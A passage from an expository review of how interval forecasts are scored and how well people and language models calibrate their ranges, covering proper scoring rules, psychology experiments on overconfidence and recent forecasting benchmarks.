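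Bracher and colleagues think this is right for epidemics, because forecasting 200 deaths when 400 occur is a worse mistake than forecasting two when four occur, although both are off by half. That argument is weaker for an earnings benchmark, where a small company may be as good a test as a large one of whether a model can interpret financial reports.

Dividing each score by the outcome makes the score improper. Suppose revenue is equally likely to be anywhere from $5 billion to $15 billion. The point forecast with the lowest expected percentage error is about $8.7 billion, well below the median of $10 billion, because the same error counts for more when the outcome is small. With a percentage tolerance, the best forecast was $13.5 billion. Two reasonable-looking measures of percentage accuracy therefore reward the same forecaster for moving away from the median in opposite directions. Dividing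 by a figure fixed before the forecast, such as last year's revenue, is safe.

Evaluators can also take logarithms of the outcome and both ends of the interval before calculating the score. The score remains proper because the 5% quantile of revenue becomes the 5% quantile of log revenue. Brehmer and Gneiting's general family of scores allows any increasing transformation. On the log scale, the $9.6–10.8 billion interval has a width of ln(10.8/9.6) = 0.118, the same as $96–108 million.

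The choice of scale can reverse a ranking. Suppose two forecasters give revenue intervals for two companies, one with revenue of $10 billion and the other with $100 million, and every interval is centred on those figures and contains the outcome. The first forecaster's intervals are $1.2 billion and $60 million wide, and the second's are $1.4 billion and $12 million. In dollars, the first forecaster has the lower, and so better, average width, at $0.63 billion against $0.71 billion. On the log scale, the second forecaster does better, at 0.13 against 0.37, because the first forecaster's interval for the smaller company is very wide relative to its revenue.

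Logarithms work for revenue but fail for quantities that can be zero or negative, such as earnings per share. They also exaggerate small differences close to zero. Neither the logarithmic scale nor the original one is correct in general, so the evaluator has to decide whether equal dollar errors or equal percentage errors should receive the same penalty.

### Cooke's criticism

Roger Cooke, who studies how to use expert judgment, objects to adding up scores for separate forecasts at all. *Comment on Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Cooke, 2022) gives the example of an expert who forecasts a 50% chance of heads on each of 100 coin tosses. Under a standard proper score, a 50% forecast scores the same for heads as for tails, so the expert's total is the same whether the coin lands heads 50 times or 100 times, even though the forecasts would clearly be poor in the second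 case.

The criticism is correct about a score considered on its own. Comparison with another forecaster would reveal the problem, since a rival who had forecast a 90% chance of heads would have a Brier score of 0.01 after 100 heads, against the expert's 0.25. When there is no rival, the evaluator needs to check calibration separately, which would show that events forecast at 50% had happened every time.

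Cooke also questions how the interval score trades width against misses. He takes an outcome that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 and calculates these expected scores:

| Interval | Claimed level | True coverage | Expected interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 to 0.95 | 90% | 90% | 0.95 |
| 0.1 to 1 | 90% | 90% | 1.00 |
| The point 0.5 | 40% | 0% | 0.83 |
| The point 0.5 | 90% | 0% | 5.00 |

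The first two intervals have the same width and coverage but different scores, again because the tail probabilities were unstated. Instructing the forecaster to leave a 5% probability on each side resolves this.

The third row is less damaging than it looks, because it compares forecasts made at different levels. A point with no chance of being right beats an honest 90% interval, but the penalty for each unit of distance is only 3.3 at the point's 40% level, compared with 20 at 90%. An honest 40% interval, from 0.3 to 0.7, has an expected score of 0.70 and beats the point. Cooke acknowledges that requiring 90% intervals blocks the trick, as the last row shows. Evaluators should therefore set the level themselves and never compare interval scores across different levels.

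## Experiments on how people set and judge intervals

Interval scores are designed for forecasters who want to score well. In everyday life, people usually give a range to answer someone's question, and a range that is almost certain to be right may not help the person who asked. Psychologists have tested how people balance being right with being useful, mostly with general-knowledge questions.

### How precise people choose to be

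In a study first reported in 1969, Alpert and Raiffa asked students for 98% intervals, and 42% of the true answers fell outside them. In *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, Yaniv and Foster (1997) investigated why. They put 42 questions, such as the height of Mount Everest and the date of the first transatlantic flight, to three groups of 43 or 44 people.

The first group answered as if a friend had asked in casual conversation. For each question they picked one of several printed scales and marked one block on it. For a date, the coarsest scale was a single block covering the whole period, and the others had blocks ranging from centuries down to single years. The second group gave 95% intervals. The third gave a best guess and a plus-or-minus error.

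The three groups' hit rates were 55%, 43% and 45%. The first group's rate falls to 46% without the answers on the coarsest scale, which were certain to contain the true value. Asking the second group for 95% coverage made little difference, since its intervals weren't significantly wider than the other groups'.

People did match their precision to their knowledge. These are the first group's hit rates on each scale, next to the rates they would have had by placing their best guess on that scale for every question:

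| Scale | Hit rate when people chose it | Hit rate if used for every question |
|---|---|---|
| Second coarsest | 51% | 67% |
| Third | 37% | 43% |
| Fourth | 46% | 24% |
| Fifth | 55% | 13% |
| Finest | 56% | 5% |

Respondents saved the fine scales for questions they knew well, so precise answers were right about as often as vague ones. In all three groups, wider intervals tended to have larger errors.

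The 95% intervals were still far too narrow. Yaniv and Foster calculated how much each person would need to widen every interval to reach 95% coverage, and the median factor was 17. Widening an estimate of 200–260 million for the US population by that factor gives a range from minus 280 million to 740 million. If errors had followed a normal distribution, a factor of about 3.5 would have raised coverage from 43% to 95%, so some of the misses must have been very large.

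### What readers prefer

People who read estimates also like precision. *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Yaniv and Foster, 1995) reports three studies in which participants ranked estimates. In one case, they saw two estimates of the number of United Nations members in 1987, 140–150 and 50–300, and learned that the true number was 159. Ninety percent preferred 140–150, although only the wider range contained 159.

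*Judgement, Graininess and Categories* (Yaniv and Foster, 1990) describes an earlier task in which respondents played a senator who had received estimates from two aides and then learned the truth. They chose which aide to consult in future. An aide who wants to be consulted again therefore has a reason not to give very wide ranges.

Yaniv and Foster summarised readers' preferences in a formula, where a lower value is better:

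L = |t − m|/g + k ln g.

In the formula, t is the true value, m is the midpoint of the interval and g is its width. The first term measures the error relative to the precision claimed, and the second penalizes width. The constant k, which Yaniv and Foster estimated at 0.74, sets the balance between them. For the United Nations question, the formula gives 3.10 for the narrow range, which most readers chose, and 4.15 for the wide one. The narrow range also gets the better interval score at a nominal level of 90%, but the wide range does at 95%. Choosing a narrow interval that misses over a wide one that contains the true value therefore isn't necessarily irrational.

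If errors are normal with standard deviation σ, the formula gives L an expected value of 0.80σ/g + 0.74 ln g, which is lowest when g is 1.08σ. An interval of that width contains the truth only 41% of the time, so someone who wanted to please these readers would miss about as often as the people in the 1997 experiments did. The match is only suggestive, because real errors on those questions were far from normal.

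One weakness of the formula is that it has no term for whether the interval was a hit. Isengildina and Mattos (2015), in *Accuracy-Informativeness Tradeoff for Interval Forecast Comparison*, asked 39 students what they would pay for various forecasts of a share price, starting from a $4-wide range priced at $30. A hit added an estimated $4 or so to what the students would pay, and each extra dollar of width subtracted about $2.50, so they valued hits in themselves as well as narrower ranges. However, the payments were hypothetical, and the amounts depend on the $30 starting price.

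### Experts who hit no more often than novices

If people narrow their intervals as they learn more, their hit rate may not improve. Yaniv and Foster suggested this as a reason why business managers' 90% intervals for questions about their own industries had hit rates of only 38–58%. They had no direct evidence for this because they hadn't compared experts with novices.

McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, made that comparison. They gave 40 questions to 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, and 43 information technology (IT) professionals. Half the questions were about the university and half about the IT industry, so each group had expertise in one subject and was a novice in the other. This design largely removes the effect of general differences between the groups, such as age. In each subject, half the questions asked for a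 percentage, such as the share of the university's students who were graduate students (13.9%), and half asked for a quantity, such as IBM's revenue in 2001 ($85.87 billion). Everyone gave 90% intervals after reading that they should expect about four misses in 40.

| Questions | Experts' hit rate | Novices' hit rate | Experts' midpoints | Experts' intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentages | 44% | 41% | Closer to the truth | Narrower |
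| Quantities | 43% | 36% | Closer to the truth | Not narrower |

On the percentage questions, the difference in hit rates wasn't statistically significant, even though the experts' intervals were both narrower and better centred. The better centring raised their hit rate by about as much as the narrower width lowered it. Anyone who looked only at hit rates would therefore wrongly conclude that knowing the subject was worthless.

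The experts had a higher hit rate on quantities, mainly because the students did badly on the IT questions. The true values for those questions averaged more than 27 billion, compared with about 12,000 for the university questions. McKenzie and colleagues suspect that students found it hard to give wide enough ranges for such large numbers.

In a second experiment, 136 students looked at the percentage questions and predicted how the two groups had done. They correctly expected experts' intervals to be narrower and better centred. They also expected novices to hit 48% of the time, which was roughly right, and experts to hit 75% of the time, which was far too high.

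A steady hit rate can hide forgetting as well as expertise. Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer (2002), in *Strategic Regulation of Grain Size in Memory Reporting*, describe a study by Fisher in which people recalled a filmed robbery. About 90% of their statements were correct both soon after the film and 40 days later. They remembered less by then, but were right just as often because their statements were vaguer.

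Width isn't a simple guide to the chance of a hit either, because its relation to hit rate depends on whether researchers group intervals by person or by question. *Inferring accuracy for judges and items* (1997) found that people who gave narrower intervals had lower hit rates, while questions that drew narrower intervals on average had higher ones. A narrow interval can mean that the person is bold or that the question is easy.

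### One range or two bounds

The wording of the request also changes the hit rate. In 2004 Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman compared two ways of asking for an 80% interval. In one, people gave a single range that they were 80% sure contained the answer. In the other, they gave two bounds, one they were 90% sure the answer was above and one they were 90% sure it was below. Those two bounds form an equal-tailed 80% interval, so both methods should produce similar answers.

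*The case for overconfidence is overstated*, an essay co-written by Matthew Mandelkern, reports a hit rate of 39% for the single ranges and 57% for the separate bounds. If errors were normally distributed, the single ranges were about 40% as wide as they should have been, and the separate bounds about 62%. A forecaster who knew nothing more about the subject could gain 18 percentage points of coverage by answering a differently worded question.

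Soll and Klayman also showed that some of the shortfall can come from inconsistent interval widths. Suppose a forecaster's 90% intervals have the right width on average, but half are 50% too narrow and half are 50% too wide. With normal errors, the narrow ones contain the truth 59% of the time and the wide ones 99%, which averages 79%. In their data, though, most of the shortfall came from intervals that were systematically too narrow for what people knew.

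Some methods for consulting experts now take account of such findings. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* describes several, including the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, that ask for the upper and lower bounds before the best estimate.

*Subjective Probability Intervals* (2004) reports that overconfidence almost disappeared when participants estimated the probability that a given interval contained the answer, instead of producing an interval themselves. *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates* describes an experiment by Teigen and Jørgensen in which participants produced 90% intervals for quantities such as the population of Spain, then gave a much lower probability, such as 50%, that their own intervals contained the answer.

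### Overconfidence or a service to the listener?

Researchers usually treat narrow intervals as a sign of overconfidence. The participants were explicitly told to be 90% or 95% sure, and warnings about the problem have helped little. Students in classroom demonstrations are often surprised by how many of their intervals miss. The mistake can also be expensive. McKenzie and colleagues mention an American manufacturer that planned a factory's capacity around its marketing staff's range for future sales. The range was too narrow, and the factory couldn't meet demand.

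Mandelkern and his co-author think the charge of overconfidence is overstated. They argue that people who answer under uncertainty are guessing, and that a good guess has to be informative as well as likely to be true. Students' reactions to the 17-fold widening support this view, since many said such ranges would be worthless. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) also supports it, finding that people often gave answers more precise than their own standard of confidence allowed, especially when they knew little. People could avoid this conflict between precision and confidence when they had the option to answer "don't know".

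The response to the 95% instruction is hard to reconcile with the explanation that people narrow their intervals to serve listeners. If people were deliberately giving up some coverage to be informative, asking for 95% coverage should have made them give up less, but it hardly changed their intervals. The intervals also didn't serve listeners well, because the students who expected experts to hit 75% of the time would have relied too heavily on intervals that hit only 44%.

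In *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration*, Hansson, Juslin and Winman propose a third explanation, that people recall a few similar cases and treat them as representative. A small sample gives a fair estimate of a proportion, so people judge a given interval well, but the sample usually understates the spread. If someone recalls four random cases, the range from the lowest to the highest has only a 60% chance of containing a fifth. A person could sincerely call that range 90% certain, without inflated confidence or a wish to help.

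Teigen and Jørgensen's result is hard to explain if people simply believe that their intervals are 90% certain, and the failure of the 95% instruction is hard to explain if they are only trying to be helpful. Most likely, many people don't treat "90%" as a precise instruction and just give a range that seems reasonable.

How to score narrow intervals depends on why forecasters give them. If narrow intervals are a sign of overconfidence, the evaluator should hold forecasters to the stated level, and the interval score penalizes misses severely. Suppose an expert's errors are normal and half as large as a novice's, but the expert's 90% intervals cover only 44% of outcomes while the novice's cover 90%. If the expert's errors have a standard deviation of 1, the expected interval scores are 8.10 for the expert and 8.25 for the novice, so overconfidence cancels nearly all the benefit of the expert's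 greater knowledge.

If people mean their intervals to be useful to listeners, that score penalises them for failing at a task they weren't attempting. Yaniv and Foster recommend reading the width as a prediction of the size of the error, and by that standard their respondents did fairly well. An evaluator who wants to measure knowledge could estimate from earlier questions how much each person's intervals need widening, and score the adjusted intervals. It is simpler to announce the scoring rule in advance, so that forecasters know exactly how large the penalty for a miss is relative to the penalty for extra width and don't have to guess what the listener wants.

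### From trivia to forecasts

These experiments are good evidence that the format of a question and the audience for an answer affect the hit rate, because researchers varied both while keeping the content of the questions the same. They are weaker evidence about forecasts of real events by people with something at stake, because most of the questions had answers that respondents could have looked up. McKenzie's students took part for course credit and the professionals as volunteers, so nobody lost anything if their intervals missed the answer.

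Incentives can change hit rates. In earlier experiments by Koriat and Goldsmith, which Goldsmith and colleagues summarise, participants could decline to answer memory questions and earned or lost money on each answer they gave. When the penalty for a mistake was ten times the reward for a correct answer, they answered more selectively and a larger share of their answers were right. They got fewer questions right in total, so the higher hit rate came from caution, not better memory.

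The evidence from professionals is mixed. McKenzie and colleagues cite a study of exchange-rate forecasts for the next day and the next week, in which professionals and well-informed amateurs both had hit rates of 40–56% with 90% intervals. The professionals tended to make better point forecasts, but their intervals were no narrower. Auditors who estimated account balances did much better, with a hit rate of 93% for 98% intervals, but they had received detailed training in probability and were allowed to revise their answers. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* concludes that plenty of practice with immediate, unambiguous feedback can reduce overconfidence, but that people rarely get such feedback.

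Published forecasts often leave out the nominal level. The US Department of Agriculture gives its price forecasts as ranges without saying how likely the price is to fall inside them. Isengildina and Mattos report that its one-quarter-ahead ranges for livestock prices from 1982 to 2002 contained the actual price 48% of the time for broiler chickens, 41% for cattle and 35% for hogs. Without a stated level, readers can't judge these hit rates, which would be terrible for 90% intervals but respectable for 40% intervals.

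## Tests of intervals given by language models

The true answer falls outside language models' intervals more often than the nominal confidence level implies, as it does with people's intervals. Researchers can ask a model thousands of questions at several nominal levels, so they can also test whether its intervals change with the level and whether an evaluator can correct them afterwards.

### Answers to the nearest power of ten

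*LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) introduces FermiEval, a benchmark built from Science Olympiad questions that call for a rough estimate. Each answer is the exponent of a power of ten. For example, covering Pennsylvania would take about 10¹³ pennies, so the correct answer is 13. A model gives its interval as two whole numbers, such as 11 and 14 for 10¹¹ to 10¹⁴.

Epstein and colleagues used 500 questions to work out corrections and another 500 to test them. Their main models were GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small Grok model, all cheap systems that newer ones have since replaced. On average, the models' 99% intervals contained the answer only 65% of the time.

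GPT-4o-mini's coverage barely changed with the level requested. The table compares the intervals it stated with intervals that Epstein and colleagues built from its token probabilities, the chances a model gives to each possible next piece of text. They added up the probabilities of whole numbers, starting with the most probable, until the total passed the requested level, then took the range from the lowest to the highest number included.

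| Level requested | Coverage, stated | Coverage, from token probabilities | Interval score, stated | Interval score, from token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% | 27.9 | 33.3 |
| 95% | 59% | 89% | 55.6 | 52.7 |
| 99% | 64% | 90% | 237.6 | 191.0 |

With 500 questions, each coverage figure has a standard error of about two points, so the differences between 63%, 59% and 64% could be due to chance. At the 90% level, token probabilities raised coverage by 22 points but made the interval score worse, because the extra width added more to the penalty than avoiding misses removed.

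For 99% intervals, each power of ten by which the true value falls outside the interval adds 200 to the score. GPT-4o-mini's average score of 237.6 therefore means that its misses were off by about three powers of ten on average.

### The perception tunnel

Epstein and colleagues explain the flat coverage with a hypothesis they call the perception tunnel, which assumes that a model has inferred a full distribution for the answer but uses only a slice of it for each query. The slice contains a fixed share β of the probability and starts at a random place. The model treats the slice as the whole distribution and reports an interval that covers 1 − α of it, which is only β(1 − α) of the full distribution.

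If β is 65% and the full distribution is right, requests for 90%, 95% and 99% intervals produce coverage of 59%, 62% and 64%. GPT-4o-mini's coverage was close to these figures.

The hypothesis also suggests asking the same question many times as a remedy. For a 90% interval with β at 65%, the lower ends would be spread evenly between the 3.25% and 38.25% quantiles of the full distribution. The 5% quantile of those lower ends is then the 5% quantile of the full distribution, which is the correct lower end. Epstein and colleagues prove that this works for a slice of any size.

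Flat coverage is weak evidence for the tunnel, however. A model that ignored the requested level and always gave a range that seemed reasonable would also show flat coverage, and people's intervals were no wider when psychologists asked them for 95% coverage. Asking the same question repeatedly could help separate the two explanations, because under the tunnel explanation the interval should move from one answer to the next. The answer format may also have contributed, since models could widen an interval only by whole powers of ten and the prompt told them to give a single number if enough of the probability lay on it.

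### Widening every interval by the same amount

Epstein and colleagues corrected the coverage with conformal adjustment, which uses a model's errors on earlier questions to decide how much to widen its later intervals. Here is a small example with nine earlier questions, answers in powers of ten and a target of 80%:

| Interval | Answer | Distance outside the interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 6 | 4 | −2 |
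| 1 to 4 | 3 | −1 |
| 8 to 10 | 9 | −1 |
| 5 to 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 to 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 7 to 9 | 10 | 1 |
| 10 to 12 | 8 | 2 |
| 4 to 5 | 8 | 3 |
| 12 to 14 | 20 | 6 |

A negative distance means the answer was inside the interval, by that distance from the nearer end. Five of the nine intervals (56%) are hits.

The evaluator sorts the distances from lowest to highest, as in the table, and picks the one in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, where n is the number of earlier questions. Here that is 0.8 × 10 = 8, and the eighth distance is 3. The evaluator then moves both ends of every new interval outwards by 3. An interval from 4 to 6 (ten thousand to a million) becomes 1 to 9 (ten to a billion). If the model's earlier intervals had been too wide, the chosen distance would have been negative and the adjustment would have narrowed the new ones.

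The method works because a new question of the same kind, ranked with the nine old ones, is equally likely to take any of the ten places. It has an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight. If it is, its answer is at most 3 outside the original interval, so the widened interval contains it. Ties can only raise that chance. If the new questions are harder than the old ones, the guarantee no longer holds.

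Conformal adjustment restores coverage without adding information about individual questions. It widens the interval for pennies in Pennsylvania and the interval for the weight of the world's ants by the same amount, even if the model has far more information about one than the other.

In the FermiEval test, the adjustment brought coverage close to the requested level for all three models. It also lowered the average interval score by 25% at the 90% level, 28% at 95% and 59% at 99%. (The 54% in the paper's abstract matches the reduction for GPT-4o-mini at 99%.) The improvement was largest at 99% because the penalty for a miss is largest at that level. These improvements matter to people who use the intervals, but they come from removing miscalibration, and the midpoints did not change.

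### Widening in proportion

An evaluator can also multiply every interval's width by the same factor. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, did this with 95% intervals from eleven models for 400 population statistics, such as the percentage of Germans who are extremely conscientious. The original intervals covered 9% to 44% of the true values, depending on the model and how much reasoning it did. After the adjustment, coverage was near 95% in most cases.

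Proportional widening preserves the model's estimates of which questions are harder. With a factor of three, an interval 2 wide becomes 6 wide and one 10 wide becomes 30 wide. Moving each end outward by 3 would instead make them 8 and 16 wide. Multiplying is better if the model gives wider intervals on questions it answers less accurately, but it can't widen an interval of zero width, which the FermiEval prompt allowed.

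The original coverage may exaggerate how overconfident the models were, because the prompt asked for a "95% confidence interval". For a survey result, that phrase usually means the margin for sampling error. If 20% of 500 people give some answer, that interval runs from about 16.5% to 23.5%. A model could report an interval of that width even if it was unsure whether the true figure was nearer 10% or 40%.

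Hobor and colleagues' results also show how unanswered questions can distort accuracy. With a small reasoning budget, DeepSeek-Reasoner ran out before giving a usable answer to 89% of the questions, and its median error on the rest was 5.9%. With a large budget, it answered every question, and its median error was 24.2%.

### Quantities in the news

*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested 11 models on forecasting questions, whereas population statistics and Fermi questions have answers that already exist. Its 1,000 questions, such as the size of the year's silver supply deficit, resolved between September 2025 and January 2026. An automated system wrote them from news articles. In the main test, models could search about 320,000 articles before giving a 90% interval.

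No model reached 90% coverage. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest with 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 with 76.4%, and DeepSeek v3.2 came last with 61.5%. GPT-5.4 covered 75.3% and the older GPT-5.1 covered 74.6%, a gap that could easily be chance, but GPT-5.1 had a clearly better interval score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave wide intervals that still missed 32% of the answers, so many of them must have been in the wrong place.

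Some of the questions required little forecasting. One of the three examples in the paper asks how much annual climate finance developed nations had agreed to provide by 2035, a figure they settled in November 2024. Another asks for the death toll by October 2025 of an Air India crash that June. A model that found the right article could give a narrow interval that was almost certain to contain the answer. Coverage would probably have been lower if all the questions had been about uncertain outcomes.

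The models did respond when the prompt named the 90% level:

| Model | Coverage, no level named | Coverage, 90% named | Interval score, no level named | Interval score, 90% named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 75.3% | 11.44 | 7.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 67.0% | 73.6% | 10.71 | 7.00 |

Part of the improvement is unsurprising, because a model has no basis for aiming at 90% coverage if the evaluator doesn't specify that level. Still, both models adjusted their intervals in the right direction. In a separate test, GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro also gave wider intervals when asked for higher confidence levels, but the intervals were always too narrow.

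More reasoning helped some models. Opus 4.5's coverage rose from 65% at low effort to 73% at high effort, and its interval score improved too. GPT-5.1 did best at medium effort. Hobor and colleagues found no consistent benefit from extra reasoning, so the effect seems to depend on the model and the task.

Coverage also fell with the number of rounds in which a model searched for articles, from about 86% after one round to 65% after five. Models kept searching when a question was hard, so, as Qin and Andriushchenko point out, the drop doesn't mean that searching made the forecasts worse.

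### Comparing scores across levels

Qin and Andriushchenko report that the interval scores of GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.5 improved as the requested level rose from 80% to 95%. Scores at different levels aren't directly comparable, because each unit by which the outcome misses the interval adds 10 to the score at 80%, 20 at 90% and 40 at 95%. Higher scores are worse, and with normal errors and a standard deviation of 1, a forecaster who gives the correct quantiles has an expected score of 3.51 at 80%, 4.13 at 90% and 4.68 at 95%.

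The models' improvement is therefore a sign that something was wrong with their 80% intervals. Scoring a model's 95% intervals at the 80% level would leave their widths and misses unchanged but cut the penalty for each miss to a quarter. The resulting score would be at least as good as the model's 95% score, which was already better than its 80% score. Both models would thus have scored better at the 80% level by giving their 95% intervals.

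### Logarithms and large answers

The benchmark calculates its interval scores on logarithms so that questions about populations don't outweigh questions about percentages. Logarithms are defined only for positive numbers, so a benchmark that uses this score must leave out or rewrite questions about quantities that can be negative, such as company profits. Even a sensible interval such as 0 to 5 deaths has infinite width on a logarithmic scale.

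Mistakes about units can also dominate the average. If the score uses natural logarithms, answering in thousands instead of millions adds about 138 to the score for that question. Fifty such mistakes in 1,000 questions would add 6.9 to the average, nearly as much as GPT-5.4's score of 7.32. An evaluator should therefore check the worst misses for unit mistakes before concluding that a model is bad at judging uncertainty.

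When Qin and Andriushchenko sorted the questions by the size of the true answer, most models' intervals contained more than 80% of answers between 1 and 10 but less than 65% of those above 100,000. They conclude that models have trouble with scale. But sorting by the true answer selects on the outcome, so even a perfectly calibrated forecaster can have low coverage in some groups.

That effect is probably small here, because most of the variation in size is predictable from the question. For example, a city's population will predictably be a larger number than an inflation rate. Suppose a forecaster is typically wrong by a factor of two, while the answers typically vary by a factor of 100. Among answers two standard deviations above the average on a logarithmic scale, well-calibrated 90% intervals would cover about 89%. The models' coverage fell much further, so most of the drop probably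 reflects real miscalibration. Sorting the questions by each model's median forecast would be a cleaner test.

Selection matters much more when most outcomes are small and hard to predict. In *Predictive Credit*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) asked DeepSeek V4 to forecast how one change in training would affect a machine-learning model's performance. Its 80% intervals covered 46–54% of all outcomes, depending on the information it received, but only 24–31% of those where performance changed by at least 0.01 in either direction. The overall coverage is good evidence of overconfidence, but the lower coverage isn't, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster's coverage would also fall if an evaluator kept only the larger changes.

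### Three shares on one day

*FinBench* (Ghosh and Devarakonda, 2026) tests financial forecasts. A model gives an 80% interval for a share's return by the end of the trading day and the probability that the return will be positive. It receives no information dated after the forecast. *FinBench* scores the interval with the interval score and the probability with the Brier score.

The published results come from a trial of 33 forecasts for Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia on one day in January 2025. The models, such as GPT-4o, were already old when the paper appeared in July 2026. Ghosh and Devarakonda say the trial is too small to rank models, and the three shares may also have moved together.

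Each model made three morning forecasts, so its hit rate could only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. The reported coverage is between 81% and 83%, so these figures can't be hit rates. GPT-4o's coverage over nine forecasts is also given as 83%, although the nearest possible values are 78% and 89%.

The trial does show how much a cut-off can matter in a short test. Four of the six models predicted all three morning directions correctly. The other two scored 67% because they gave Microsoft a 55% and a 56% chance of a positive return, and its return wasn't positive. If both had given it 49%, they would also have scored 100%, but their Brier scores for that forecast would have improved only from about 0.31 to 0.24.

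### Has coverage improved?

Coverage has improved on some tasks, but the newest models still give intervals that are much too narrow on others. The best evidence of progress comes from *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026), which gave models the plans economists had registered before their studies and asked for 80% intervals for the results. The full set contained 1,459 results from 36 papers. Each model forecast results only from papers released after its reported cutoff date and had no web access.

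GPT-5.1's intervals covered 65.3% of the results. Those of five other models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, covered between 74.7% and 82.9%, and none of those figures was statistically distinguishable from 80%. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 answered the same questions, so easier questions can't explain the difference in their coverage. The models also tended to give wider intervals for results they predicted less well.

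Experimental results may be unusually suitable for interval forecasts. Part of the error comes from who happens to take part in a study, and a model can estimate its size from the planned number of participants. Where Vivalt could separate this part out, it accounted for nearly 40% of GPT-6 Astra's mean squared error. Someone forecasting next year's silver deficit has no such guide to the likely size of the error.

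Good average coverage can also hide poor coverage on particular kinds of question. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) tested TimesFM-3, a Google model trained to continue numerical series, on nine kinds of simulated data. Its 80% intervals covered 80–83% of outcomes on average, however long the series was, but coverage in individual scenarios ranged from 58% to 92%. In the simulation with a sudden break in the series, classical methods covered at least 97% of outcomes. TimesFM-3 covered fewer, but its intervals were about half as wide and it had the best interval score.

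The strongest evidence against general progress comes from simulated business data. *Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the records of an invented food-delivery company in New York. Across 4,553 forecasts, the models' 80% intervals covered 44.8% of outcomes. Outside December, intervals that assumed no change covered 66%, compared with 44.7% for the models.

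These tests used different nominal levels, so their coverage figures don't share a scale. One way to compare them is to ask how wide the intervals were relative to intervals with the right coverage. The last column estimates this on the assumption that errors are normal and centred on the forecast:

| Test | Nominal level | Coverage | Width relative to a correct interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epstein and colleagues | 99% | 65% | 36% |
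| Hobor and colleagues | 95% | 9–44% | 6–30% |
| Qin and Andriushchenko | 90% | 62–79% | 53–76% |
| Vivalt, GPT-5.1 | 80% | 65% | 73% |
| Vivalt, five other models | 80% | 75–83% | 89–107% |
| Ning and colleagues | 80% | 46–54% | 48–57% |
| Tomitsuka and colleagues | 80% | 45% | 46% |

The table doesn't show steady improvement over time, because the questions differ too much. The models in the last row include some of the newest, yet their intervals appear narrower relative to their errors than those of the older models that forecast quantities in the news. Only tests that use the same questions for old and new models can measure progress. Vivalt's test and Qin and Andriushchenko's both do this. In the latter, newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally had better coverage than their predecessors.

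### Misses that more width won't fix

Whether widening the intervals would help depends on why they miss. In *CausalDS* (2026), which tests AI agents on estimating causal effects from data, every model's 95% intervals contained the true effect less than 95% of the time. Of the intervals that missed, 72% were centred in roughly the right place but too narrow, so widening them moderately could turn many of them into hits.

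The food-delivery forecasts often failed for a different reason. Models analysed the wrong quantity or overlooked a change in the business. In one task, the company paid couriers $1.44 million in April to bring them up to the minimum wage. That same month it began restricting when they could work, and it kept tightening the limits. A forecast of the same payment for May would have been off by $1.41 million. Intervals wide enough to allow for such mistakes in every forecast would be useless for ordinary months.

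Models can also widen their intervals without gaining coverage. Ning and colleagues gave DeepSeek V4 cards meant to explain why changes in training should work, though more than half of the cards were blank. The cards made its intervals 21% wider on average, but coverage went from 51.4% to 49.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. In another set of experiments, intervals for one measure became more than nine times as wide on average when the model received an explanation, while coverage rose only from 48.8% to 51.3%.

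### What newer benchmarks score

Several benchmarks from late 2026 use interval scores, which are more informative than coverage but still need careful reading. In one of Tomitsuka and colleagues' tasks, 46 of 47 intervals contained the company's June pay bill, and 32 point forecasts were within 3% of it, but the average grade was only 4.8 out of 100. The grade compared each forecast with the company's own plan, and the typical interval was nearly three times as wide as the plan's. When the researchers regraded forecasts from an easier version of the task, changing only the reference they were graded against, the average grade fell from 84.7 to 6.0.

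Scoring forecasts against a reference can also reward overconfidence. A common method divides the forecast's score by the reference's score on the same outcome, and counts anything worse than the reference as zero. Tomitsuka and colleagues calculated that under that rule, honest intervals would be the best choice for only 18.6% of their forecasts, while narrower ones would be better for 71.9%. They used a different formula, under which honest intervals were best for 96.7%.

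Systems with similar hit rates can have very different interval scores. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving with Open Worlds*, ran GPT-5.6 Sol inside five agent systems. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions ranged only from 69.5% to 72.3%, but on numerical questions, a relative version of the weighted interval score ranged from 0.865 for the best system to 4.152 for the worst. The two measures cover different questions, which could explain part of the contrast.

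Siddiqui and Perera (2026), in *RehearsalBench*, provide a clearer case because their results on direction and size come from the same forecasts. They asked ten models how changes such as extra staff or an AI voice agent would affect simulated bank call centres. On average, every model got the direction of each effect right, so a hit rate for direction would barely have separated them. But the models predicted that about five times as many customers would call back after dealing with the voice agent as did in the simulation.

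Siddiqui and Perera ranked the models by interval score and found nearly the same order when the models forecast the effects of 33 real changes at organisations. They think part of the match reflects how well each model judges its own uncertainty. If so, that ability partly carries over between settings, although ten models are a small sample for that conclusion.

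## Benchmarks of yes-or-no forecasts by language models

Most forecasting benchmarks for language models use questions about whether an event will happen, and models usually answer with a probability. Researchers can score those answers by accuracy, usually with a 50% cut-off, or by the Brier score. The two measures often rank models differently.

### Accuracy and the Brier score on the same forecasts

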